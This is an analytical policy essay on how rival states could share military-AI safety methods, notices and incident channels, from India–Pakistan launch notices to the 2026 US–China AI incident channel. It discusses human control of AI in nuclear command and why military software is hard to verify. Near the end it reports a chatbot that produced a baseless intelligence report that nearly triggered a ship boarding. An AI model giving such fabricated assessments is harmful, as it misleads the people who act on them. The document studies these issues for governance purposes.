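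The Americans considered offering Pakistan permissive action links, which are coded locks for nuclear weapons, but decided not to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state, so American lawyers worried that help with the weapons themselves would break it. Pakistani officers also objected, because they suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch with which Washington could disable their weapons.

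Pakistan accepted the equipment and the courses but was reluctant to show American officials where or how it used the equipment, because that could have revealed where it kept its weapons. Washington therefore could not measure how much safer the arsenal had become. No Pakistani weapon is known to have been stolen, but that was also true before 2001, so it does not show that the aid worked. Pakistani officials say they have developed their own code locks.

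Pakistan would not put an American locking device inside its weapons, even though the two countries were then partners against al-Qaeda. It is unlikely to be more willing to accept safety software from India, since code can hide a back door at least as easily as a lock can. A rival is more likely to accept a method that its own engineers can build and check.

### What governments have promised about military AI

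States have written several texts about military AI since 2023. None of them creates a shared test or an inspection.

The shortest of these agreements is the only one between two nuclear-armed rivals. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, interprets the agreement more broadly, as meaning that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. The two presidents mentioned only the decision. They did not say whether a machine may assess the warning that the decision depends on, or draft the options a president chooses from.

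SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) finds the same gap in states' commitments to human control generally. Lora Saalman, a researcher at SIPRI, still considers the Lima statement an important point of agreement, although both countries show signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, proposed in May that officials and experts from both countries hold working-level talks on the details.

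The final version of the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, from November 2023, covers engineering in more detail. States that endorse it say their armed forces should test AI systems rigorously throughout their service life, train operators to understand the systems' limits, and have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses. The armed forces should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and respond to it, for example by switching a system off. Each government decides what counts as rigorous testing. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) lists Britain, Canada, the EU states, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the declaration's supporters. The first version, from February 2023, also called for human control of actions critical to nuclear use, but the final one left that out.

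REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, has produced three documents. In the first, a "call to action" agreed in The Hague in 2023, participants asked states to develop national policies and exchange good practice. The Seoul "blueprint" of 2024 added a provision on human control over actions critical to decisions on nuclear weapons. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a text with 20 principles, including risk assessment, testing and training. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that neither the United States nor China signed, although China sent a delegation.

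In September 2025, a commission of experts that advises REAIM recommended barring AI programs from ever being able to authorise a nuclear strike, and setting up a permanent dialogue among states. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* considers such measures increasingly unlikely. It cites the 2025 US national security strategy, which promises American dominance in autonomous weapons, and a January 2026 Pentagon memo on adopting AI faster.

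In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, affirming that international law applies at every stage of a system's life and asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second resolution, in 2025, arranged informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026. Another 2025 resolution, on AI in nuclear command, called for human control, but several nuclear-armed states opposed it. The Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, so they don't require even the states that voted for them to test anything. Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, said in Beijing in 2026 that a global convention on military AI remains unlikely in the short term (Yang, South China Morning Post).

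### Which methods could rivals share?

AI safety methods are hard to share because the same knowledge can make a weapon work better. RAND warns that by helping to make Chinese AI safer, the United States could also help China advance its AI. RAND suggests avoiding technical work and focusing on risk-management protocols and incident reporting.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) are somewhat more open to sharing technical work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* assesses whether joint research in each area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. It finds that shared protocols and research into how to verify claims about AI may be suitable. The paper covers AI safety research in general, and because armed forces have more to hide than civilian laboratories, the same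 test would probably rule out more areas for military AI.

By that standard, rivals could separate five kinds of safety method roughly as follows.

| Method | What rivals could share | What each would keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Test procedures | Conditions to test, number of trials, pass mark | Test data, results, known weaknesses |
| Incident categories | Definitions and invented examples | Logs and sensor recordings |
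| Fail-safe design | What a system should do when it loses contact or its sensors disagree | Code, radio frequencies, shutdown commands |
| Operator training | Lessons on misplaced trust, exercises with planted errors | Tactics and rules of engagement |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | A list of tasks that only people may perform | How the command system works |

#### Test procedures

Part of any test procedure is ordinary statistics, which nobody needs to keep secret. An army might want to show, for example, that its image-recognition software mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher in fewer than one case in a thousand. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For that chance to fall to 5%, *n* must be about 3/*p*. The army therefore needs roughly 3,000 trials without an error to be 95% confident that the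 rate is below one in a thousand, and roughly 300 for one in a hundred.

Two rivals could agree on that number and on a list of conditions that the trials should include, such as snow, smoke, dusk and damaged vehicles. The list matters as much as the number, because three thousand successes in a desert prove little about performance in a Himalayan winter, and a wartime enemy will look for untested conditions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) identifies poor reliability in unfamiliar environments as one of the main risks of weapons that use AI for targeting.

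Test results are much more dangerous to share than test procedures. If one army reveals that its software fails in fog, its rival could attack in fog. The test images are sensitive too, since they show what the army expects to find and could help an opponent design camouflage.

Neither rival could check that the other had run the trials, but this matters less for shared safety methods than for a promise to limit weapons. McNaughton's speech could be useful without inspections of Soviet warheads, because the Soviet leadership had its own reasons to want locks on them. An army also has its own reasons to avoid bombing the wrong convoy. That incentive weakens when a safeguard puts the army at a disadvantage in combat, for instance by delaying a weapon's response.

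#### Incident categories

If both sides agreed on categories of incident, they would describe what went wrong in the same terms. One category would cover drones that stray across a border after losing their radio link, another would cover drones that attack the wrong target, and a third would cover systems that an outsider has hacked. Agreeing on the categories reveals almost nothing about any particular system, which is why RAND counts incident reporting among the safer topics.

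In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson, an American researcher at the Brookings Institution, ranks ways a military AI crisis could begin, and the possible responses, to find those that Washington and Beijing might agree to govern first. Xiao (2025), in a Chinese reply under the same title, praises the ranking but adds that strategic rivalry makes real dialogue difficult. Agreed definitions would not remove that difficulty, but they would spare officials from arguing about terms during an incident. The older US–Russian cyber notifications were probably rare partly because nobody had clearly defined what to report.

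#### Fail-safe design

A fail-safe is a rule for what a machine does when something breaks. For example, a drone that loses contact with its operator might hold fire and fly home. Two rivals could adopt that principle without sharing code, much as the Soviet Union could adopt the idea of a lock on nuclear weapons without the American circuit diagram.

Sharing the details of a safeguard can help an opponent exploit it. If a drone aborts its mission when it loses a particular radio signal, an opponent who knows which signal can easily defend against the drone by jamming it. Publishing even the general rule carries some of this risk, because it tells the opponent that jamming is worth trying. Software safeguards also lack the physical protection of a nuclear lock, which sits inside a device that is hard to open. Someone who obtains a copy of a program may be able to remove the safeguard and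 run the rest.

The 1972 agreement suggests that rivals could start with fail-safes whose effects the other side can see. For example, a rule could require uncrewed boats to keep their distance from foreign warships, show the proper signals and never make mock attacks. A lookout with binoculars could check compliance, and officers could raise violations at a yearly meeting, as the American and Soviet navies did, without discussing the software. Such a rule would not work for a decision-support system inside a headquarters, because nobody outside can observe its mistakes until a commander acts on them.

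#### Operator training

Training is perhaps the easiest method to share. An instructor can insert false targets into an exercise and count how many the operators accept without checking. This works with any army's software and exposes the automation bias that makes a wrong recommendation dangerous. Pakistan sent people on American courses even though it would not show American visitors its storage sites.

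However, rival officers who trained together could learn something about each other's habits under pressure. Exchanging written exercises instead would avoid most of this risk, but the officers would lose the personal contact that Ding and RAND think makes later cooperation possible.

#### Limits on AI in nuclear command

Limits on AI in nuclear command are promises about use, whereas the other methods are techniques. Such limits reveal no engineering details, but they are hard to define. War on the Rocks notes that the Pentagon has worked on using AI to protect its nuclear command systems from cyberattack. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether would forbid that use, while a promise that covers only the launch order would allow AI almost everywhere else.

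The researchers Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, make the most specific recent proposals in *Advancing human control of military AI*, which Brookings published in September 2026. The two belong to an unofficial US–Chinese dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Baptista and Chen (2026) summarise both proposals in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

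Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous program could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell whether the attack had been ordered. Jiang proposes two red lines: AI must not decide independently to use nuclear weapons, and it must not attack nuclear command systems autonomously. He also wants to protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare, and to set up a military hotline for AI incidents.

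Jiang's most useful suggestion may be a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, both governments could use the phrase in good faith even if one requires an officer to examine the evidence and the other only requires him to press a button. The definition might specify what the officer must see, how long he must have and whether he can refuse without permission. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September, though later that month they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents.

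These limits would be the hardest of the five to verify, because a cyberattack looks much the same to its victim whether a person or a program started it, and no foreign officer will watch a nuclear command post at work. For now, the limits would mainly give each military a reason to build a human check into its own procedures, and give officials who favour such a check something to cite.

### Would states use a safer system more readily?

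Shared safety methods could backfire if they made commanders more willing to use AI. An army that distrusts its targeting software may keep it away from a disputed border. If shared test procedures make the software more reliable, the army may deploy it there, and the rival will face more AI-assisted weapons.

Whether better testing reduces accidents depends on how much more the systems are used as a result. Suppose an army flies 100 autonomous missions a year, each with a 2% chance of a serious error, so it can expect two errors a year. If better testing cuts the chance to 0.5%, the army can expect fewer errors than before unless it flies at least 400 missions a year.

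That calculation counts only mistakes. The extra 300 missions might include deliberate attacks that the army would not have attempted with worse software, and the rival would object to those even if they hit the intended target. A more reliable system for finding missile launchers could also make a rival more afraid of losing its nuclear forces, which is one of the routes to inadvertent escalation.

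Nuclear locks made it less dangerous to station weapons with troops abroad, which may have made it easier for Washington to leave them there. But a lock only blocks unauthorised use and does not improve a warhead's range, accuracy or yield. The 1972 rules likewise made encounters between warships safer without giving either navy a better weapon. There is no good way to tell whether captains sailed closer to each other because they trusted the rules.

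The objection therefore applies to some safety methods much more than to others. A fail-safe that holds fire when contact is lost makes a drone less useful where jamming is heavy, so it gives commanders no new reason to send one. A rule that a human must start any attack on nuclear command systems also restricts use. Tests that help engineers build a more accurate target recogniser make the weapon both safer and more attractive. Training falls in between, because it teaches operators both when to distrust a system and when to rely on it.

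Armed forces are already using AI in conventional war, so keeping it unreliable is not a promising alternative. An army that uses AI anyway will make fewer mistakes if it has better tests. Baptista and Chen quote China's state security minister, who wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the US–Israeli war with Iran.

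The objection is strongest for early warning. A government with six minutes of warning might trust a well-tested program enough to plan a launch on its advice, which it would never have done with a poor one. That trust is especially risky because real crises are rare. India or Pakistan could run thousands of successful trials against simulated missiles and still not know how often the program would falsely report an attack during a real crisis. If rivals share ways of testing such software, they would do better to agree first that its output alone cannot trigger a launch.

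## What could states tell each other about military AI, and what would it cost them?

A state can check a neighbour's notice of a missile test against the day and path of the launch, but it has no similar way to check a notice about most military software. For example, when an army starts using a program that sorts drone footage and marks likely targets, satellites and radars detect nothing that a neighbour could compare with the notice.

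Software can also change after the notice. A missile doesn't change between the day engineers prepare it and the day it flies, but the army might retrain its target-marking program two weeks after announcing it, and the new version may make different mistakes. The same program can also serve several purposes. If a logistics officer used it to count lorries and an artillery officer used it to choose which lorries to shell, a notice that mentioned only the counting would be accurate but misleading.

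Perry World House thinks people overstate the problem of speed, because armed forces absorb technology slowly enough for an agreement reached now to stay relevant for years. That is convincing for large changes, such as an air force's adoption of drone swarms, which requires new units and training. It is less convincing for a program already in service, because an overnight update can change how the program classifies a convoy without any reorganisation. A notice about a unit's exercise would therefore stay accurate longer than a notice about its software version.

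Anand and Nagaich (2026), two Indian army officers, one of them retired, make a related distinction in a paper for the United Service Institution of India, a military think tank in New Delhi. They separate capability-based measures, in which a state discloses what its AI systems can do, from behaviour-based measures, which concern how the state would act in a given situation. They call it utopian to expect hostile states to declare their real capabilities, but they think behaviour-based measures are achievable. Their recommendations do not fully follow this reasoning, because they also want states to disclose breakthroughs that could lead to autonomous warfare, which are among the capabilities a state would most want to hide.

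### Which activities could a state announce?

The United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has published ten suggested confidence-building measures for AI, and none of them resembles a launch notice. In May 2024 diplomats from a selected group of states scored each suggestion from 1 to 4, once for how acceptable it was politically and once for how much good it would do. Puscas reports the averages, which include these:

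| Suggested measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular talks between armed forces on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how the state reviews the legality of AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
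| Set up a UN expert group on such measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The diplomats found a national strategy easiest to accept, but expected more from an agreement on high-risk uses. They rated talks between armed forces highly for both acceptability and expected benefit. The differences are small, and Puscas warns that another group of states might have answered differently. The diplomats were also rating measures for the world in general, so the results are weak evidence of what India would accept from Pakistan.

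*Trust by Design?* (Marijan, 2025) proposes measures closer to a launch notice. States would notify each other of major tests or deployments of certain autonomous systems, and exchange observers at AI exercises. Trials and exercises are the activities most like a missile test, because they usually happen outdoors, in a known place and over a few days. India and Pakistan already announce their major military exercises, so they could also state whether autonomous drones will take part. States would find observers harder to accept, because observers would learn much more than a notice contains.

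Marijan also proposes an international registry to which states would report every year on AI in their armed forces, including accidents and near misses. The yearly forms under the Biological Weapons Convention are a discouraging precedent. According to Puscas, states have submitted few of them, and irregularly. Some governments lack the staff, but unwillingness is the bigger problem. Others may report no major change despite large advances in their biotechnology industries. Poor coordination between agencies may also lead to honest mistakes that can look like concealment. Critics also warned that scientific advances could make the questions on the forms outdated, which would probably happen sooner with a form about military AI.

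In a 2021 CNAS report, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the US–Soviet naval rules of 1972. States would agree on how their autonomous vehicles should behave when they meet, and could tell each other about likely deployments in disputed areas. The idea has had some support in both the United States and China. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese armed forces, cited the same 1972 agreement in a February 2020 article that called for US–Chinese confidence-building measures, including on military AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* later repeated Horowitz and Scharre's proposal.

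A deployment notice exposes a state more than a trial notice, because it reveals where forces are when they might have to fight. Rules for machines that meet in disputed areas would also have to remain workable in combat. Horowitz and Scharre draw a lesson from maritime prize law, which for centuries governed how warships and privateers, far from their governments, could treat the ships they met in wartime. It broke down in the First World War because a submarine that obeyed it had to surface, where an enemy could easily sink it. An autonomous boat that has to identify itself before acting could be exposed to attack in the same way.

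States could also agree to keep autonomous systems out of certain areas. Horowitz and Scharre's examples are a demilitarised zone, an airliner route and waters claimed by two countries. Thomas Shugart, in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), similarly suggests exclusion zones for armed uncrewed vehicles. The most dangerous areas are often those where the border is disputed, and a government may fear that keeping its drones out would weaken its claim. Horowitz and Scharre therefore expect such zones to work best where both sides accept that a dispute exists and already have rules for keeping their forces apart.

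Declarations about AI in nuclear command could go beyond a pledge that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that nuclear-armed states promise not to put these weapons on uncrewed submarines or aircraft. When they wrote, they knew of no state that had deployed such a system, so states would have given up little, but Russia would now have to give up its Poseidon underwater drone. They also suggest ruling out "dead hand" systems, which would retaliate automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders. Without automatic retaliation, a government that fears such an attack might be more tempted to strike first or to launch on an ambiguous warning.

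### A notice form for a drone swarm

The following notice takes the short form that India and Pakistan use for missile tests and adapts it to a trial of an autonomous drone swarm. It is an illustration, and neither government has proposed it.

> The Government of ____ informs the Government of ____ that its armed forces will fly ten or more uncrewed aircraft together in a trial between ____ and ____. All flights will stay inside the area with these corners: ____. The aircraft will / will not carry live weapons. The trial area keeps to the agreed distances from the International Boundary and the Line of Control.

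The table compares the main clauses of the 2005 agreement, as India's Ministry of External Affairs publishes it, with the same clauses applied to a swarm. The last column marks which clauses would fail for decision-support software.

| Clause | Missile test (2005) | Swarm trial (illustration) | Decision-support software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What requires a notice | Flight test of a surface-to-surface ballistic missile | Trial with ten or more military uncrewed aircraft flying together | Fails: no visible event marks the start of a trial |
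| How early | Three days before a five-day window | The same | Fails: staff can update a program and use it within the hour |
| Distance from the border | 40 km for the launch site, 75 km for the impact area | At least 40 km for the edge of the trial area, more for aircraft with a long range | Fails: a distant computer can recommend a strike at the border |
| Route | Must not cross the border or come within 40 km of it | Must stay inside the announced area | Fails: the software has no route |
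| Public warning | To pilots and ships | To pilots, and to ships if the trial is at sea | Fails: the software creates no area to avoid |
| Channel | Foreign offices and high commissions | The same, with a copy over the military hotline | Works |
| Confidentiality | Confidential unless both agree otherwise | The same | Works |
| Review | Yearly talks | The same | Works |

The illustrative form does not contain the word "autonomous". Shugart points out that an outsider cannot readily tell whether an uncrewed vehicle is steering itself or being controlled remotely. If only autonomous flights required notice, an air force could avoid giving it by claiming that people were flying the drones. A rule based on the number of aircraft gives the neighbour something it can observe, but it also covers some ordinary remote-controlled flights and misses a single autonomous drone.

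The distances need more thought than they did for missiles, because a drone that loses contact with its operators might fly in any direction until its power runs out. Its possible range is its speed multiplied by its remaining flight time. A small drone flying at 60 km/h with 20 minutes of power left can travel 20 km, so a 40 km margin is enough. A larger one flying at 150 km/h with two hours left can travel 300 km, and a margin that wide would rule out much of Pakistan's territory. The two sides could instead require a separate device that brings down any aircraft leaving the trial area, but neither could check from outside that the other had fitted it.

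A swarm can change course in flight, like the cruise missiles that the 2005 agreement leaves out. The form therefore gives an area instead of a path, which reveals more than the missile form does.

If an Indian radar crew detected forty drones circling inside the announced area on the announced day, the crew would have an innocent explanation. If six of the drones then left the area and headed for the border, the crew would know that something was wrong, but would need someone to call to find out whether it was a malfunction or an attack.

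For decision-support software, only the clauses about sending, protecting and reviewing notices would still work. A state could instead describe how its officers use the software. Marijan wants governments to reveal more about time pressure, operator training and safeguards, and cites Israel's use of such systems in Gaza as an example of what outsiders do not know. Journalists reported that some operators spent about 20 seconds on each target, often only to confirm that it was a man. Israel has not disclosed its procedures, so outsiders cannot tell how typical that was. A government could declare that its officers must spend at least ten minutes on each target. A rival would want to know about this rule but could not check whether officers followed it.

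### How much openness is too much?

Every disclosure gives the recipient information it could use in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, base a theory of arms limits on this problem. In their model, one state can arm in secret, and another can respond with force or weapons of its own, or offer a better settlement in return for restraint. A deal between them requires the first state to reveal enough for the second to have a good chance of catching it if it cheats, but not so much that the second would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal.

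A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how the two conditions can conflict. Suppose two rivals agree to keep armed drones out of a border zone, and let *p* be the chance that the information they share exposes a violation. A state that breaks the agreement gains 6 points if nobody notices and loses 4 if the other side catches it. Cheating does not pay as long as

4*p* ≥ 6(1 − *p*), which means *p* ≥ 0.6.

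The same information would help the recipient plan an attack. Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 5 points to the recipient. Attacking is worth 2 points if the recipient has learned nothing, plus *s* × *p* for what it has learned. The recipient will keep the agreement as long as

2 + *s* × *p* ≤ 5, which means *p* ≤ 3/*s*.

If *s* is 4, the upper limit is 0.75, and any level of openness between 0.6 and 0.75 satisfies both sides. If *s* is 10, the upper limit falls to 0.3 and no level is acceptable, because cheating is still worthwhile at 0.3 and the recipient benefits from attacking at 0.6.

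*s* depends on what else the information gives away. Coe and Vaynman argue that openness is most dangerous where the weapon is kept near other secrets, as it is on a military base in a closed society. They also argue that inspectors have to look harder for anything small, quick to produce or similar to civilian equipment. They expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because a warship is large and looks nothing like a merchant ship. Decision-support software presents all these difficulties. To show that officers had not used it for a forbidden purpose, an army might have to disclose the software's logs, which could also record what the army's sensors had detected and what its commanders were planning.

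Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three historical cases, including the inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a belief that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never gave Washington enough confidence that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited the building of large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections.

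The naval case suggests that states can avoid the drawbacks of disclosure when their own radars and satellites detect enough of a rival's violations. In the numerical example, a 60% detection rate is enough for the two sides to keep the agreement without sharing anything.

Notices also have an advantage over the limits that Coe and Vaynman study, because a state gains much less by failing to announce a drone trial than by secretly building a banned weapon. Suppose an undetected violation gains 1 point instead of 6. The lower limit then falls to 0.2, because 4*p* ≥ 1 − *p*. Even if *s* is 10, levels of openness between 0.2 and 0.3 are now acceptable. The range is narrow and the numbers are invented, but they illustrate why rivals who could never agree to limit military AI might still announce some of what they do with it.

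Better sensors could make disclosure less necessary or more dangerous. A rival with excellent satellites, for example, might not need notice of a drone trial. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) examines technologies such as small satellites and AI, which help states collect and process information about each other. These technologies do not always make agreements easier, because the information that exposes cheating can also help an attacker.

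Like a launch notice, a notice of a swarm trial would tell a neighbour's intelligence service when to watch. The service could then record the drones' radio signals and study their manoeuvres. Shugart warns that a rival might also provoke an uncrewed vehicle to see how it reacts. The reaction reveals something about the vehicle's programming if it is autonomous, or about its operators' training if people are controlling it.

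Sharing information may be riskier for the weaker side. A government with a few hidden launchers has more to lose from one accidental disclosure than a government with hundreds. Shugart reports that Chinese experts tend to think verification favours the stronger power, and that Beijing sees trust as a condition for verification, while Western governments usually hope verification will create trust.

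### Why states wait

States usually restrict a technology only after at least one of them has it. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, a working paper revised in May 2026, Canfil (2019) argues that secrecy is a large part of the reason. A state with an early lead hides its work so that others cannot copy it, but secrecy also makes it hard for states to judge each other's progress. The leader sees little reason to accept restrictions on a weapon that nobody else seems to have. By the time it learns that others are catching up, the technology has usually emerged or is already in service, and the leader is in a competition it can neither win nor leave. In Canfil's account, only an unusually far-sighted state that suspects its lead will be short has an incentive to negotiate early.

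Canfil supports this with a formal model, case studies of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and data on early restrictions since 1850. Perry World House lists the wish to stay flexible early in the adoption of a technology as one obstacle to agreements on AI, citing his article *The Opacity Trap* (2026).

The 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan is consistent with this, since it left out cruise missiles when Pakistan's were still new. But one omission is only weak evidence.

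Canfil writes about restrictions, but a notice leaves a state free to build what it likes, so governments should have less reason to put off notification. But a notice also reveals progress, which the state that is ahead wants to hide. A state with a good drone swarm may not want its rival to know how often it flies, and a state with a poor one may not want anyone to watch. Regular notices would also give the leading state an early sign that its rival was catching up. Its willingness to give up some secrecy for that sign probably depends on how long it expects its lead to last.

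There is also a practical argument for not waiting. Perry World House notes that much military AI has commercial origins, so the standards and testing practices behind it are already partly public. An agreement can refer to these without exposing a classified programme.

### What outsiders can check

Shugart sorts claims about uncrewed vehicles by whether a rival could readily check them. The table covers most of his list.

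| Claim | Could a rival check it? |
|---|---|
| The vehicle carries no visible weapons | Yes for some vehicles, by looking |
| It is outside a certain area, or below a certain speed | Yes, if sensors can detect it |
| It follows agreed rules in routine encounters | Yes, by watching it |
| It is broadcasting its true position | Yes, by comparing the broadcast with radar |
| A person is controlling it | Not readily |
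| It will hold fire if another vehicle comes too close | Not readily |
| Only a certain number are in the area | Not readily, because small vehicles are easy to hide |
| A particular state owns or controls it | Not readily, because several states may have bought the same model |
| It carries no nuclear weapon | Not readily |

The last row creates a problem for Shugart's own recommendation that the United States and China promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. He can defend the promise only by arguing that both sides might keep it for their own reasons.

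The list dates from 2024, but better AI has not since removed the main obstacle, which is access. In 2026, Anand and Nagaich still describe military software as very difficult to verify. They note that armed forces want to keep their capabilities confidential, that suppliers guard their intellectual property, and that people often exaggerate what AI systems can do. They also mention the "black box" problem, where even a system's users may not understand why a neural network reached a decision.

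Even if Pakistan let an Indian engineer examine a drone's software, and she analysed it perfectly, she would learn only about the copy she had received. Pakistan could give her a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the program, so that she could later check whether another copy was identical. But she would need access to the drones at the border to know which copy they were running, and every legitimate update would change the fingerprint. Regular access would also show Indian forces where the drones were and how to defeat them.

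A state could mark its autonomous vehicles with special lights or radio signals, as Horowitz and Scharre suggest. A rival could easily detect the signal but could not tell whether it was true, since a state can put the same light on any vehicle. Even a truthful signal could mislead, because operators have sometimes misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing, and a foreign observer would know far less. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal that others trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

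These difficulties matter less for notices of visible activity. If a government announces that forty drones will fly in a certain area on Thursday, its neighbour can watch to see whether they do. The neighbour cannot check in this way a declaration that the government's software never selects a target without an officer's approval. Horowitz and Scharre make the same argument for rules about how vehicles behave. Shugart also advises negotiators to concentrate on what each side can check, since rivals who already distrust each other will suspect violations of anything they cannot check, whether or not they occur.

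However, good behaviour in peacetime is weak evidence of behaviour in a crisis. A drone that has kept its distance from foreign ships for years could behave differently after one software update. Shugart thinks governments might set such rules aside in a serious crisis, and under his proposal either side could suspend most of the measures at any time. Monitoring also does not stop a state that wants to cause trouble. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft harassed and collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. Shugart doubts that any confidence-building measure would have prevented this.

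Limiting notices to visible activity would also leave out decision-support software, which may influence how a government interprets a warning when it has only minutes to respond. States can offer little more than unverified statements about that software. Lawfare observes that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing, and easier still when there is no agreed rule that lets other states call the conduct a violation. A public statement about how officers must use such software would at least provide a rule. If a leak or investigation later produced evidence of a violation, other governments could hold the state to that statement.

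## What would a warning channel for AI incidents have to do?

States can usefully announce few of their military uses of AI in advance, but they can explain an accident once it has begun. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create an incident channel for this purpose. They have published very little about how it would work, so outsiders must infer most of its design from what it would need to achieve.

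### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Official US–Chinese talks on AI began in Geneva in May 2024, then stopped for more than two years. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume them. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Lonergan reports that American officials proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI-related national security incidents.

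Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On 26 September the White House published its account of what the two governments had agreed, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI, which differ mainly in one term.

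| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless as long as both governments treat the terms as synonyms. But read literally, "super intelligence" covers only systems more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting a faulty drone could argue that its image-recognition software didn't qualify.

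In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. China's public summary did not mention testing or pre-release checks.

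It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the channel. In its only sentence on AI, Xi calls for more communication about the technology's risks and for keeping it under human control.

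The two governments may count that conversation as the exchange. By early December, neither seems to have announced a separate meeting of officials, any agreed rules or the opening of the channel. There is no public evidence that the channel is operating, though they could have set it up without announcing it.

### Does the channel cover military systems?

Neither text mentions military AI. Bessent spoke of incidents involving a country's "SI models" and of tests before release, which sounds more like commercial models than drones or targeting systems. But the American proposal in New York concerned national security incidents, which a commercial model can also cause, especially if an army uses it.

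The institutions involved also suggest a civilian arrangement. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade talks. The Chinese text covers the armed forces in a separate paragraph, which doesn't mention AI. In that paragraph, the two militaries agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) also treats the memorandum and the AI channel as separate items.

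An accident with a military AI system could therefore fall under both arrangements or neither. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose adapting existing defence channels to cover military AI in the physical world and setting up new groups for the rest. CNAS argued in May that military AI was the most promising subject for US–Chinese talks because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation, but the two governments seem to have started with a different subject.

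A near miss that CNN reported in September, citing four sources, shows why the gap matters. That spring, an American special operations analyst had reportedly used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. This account comes from *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published by the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter.

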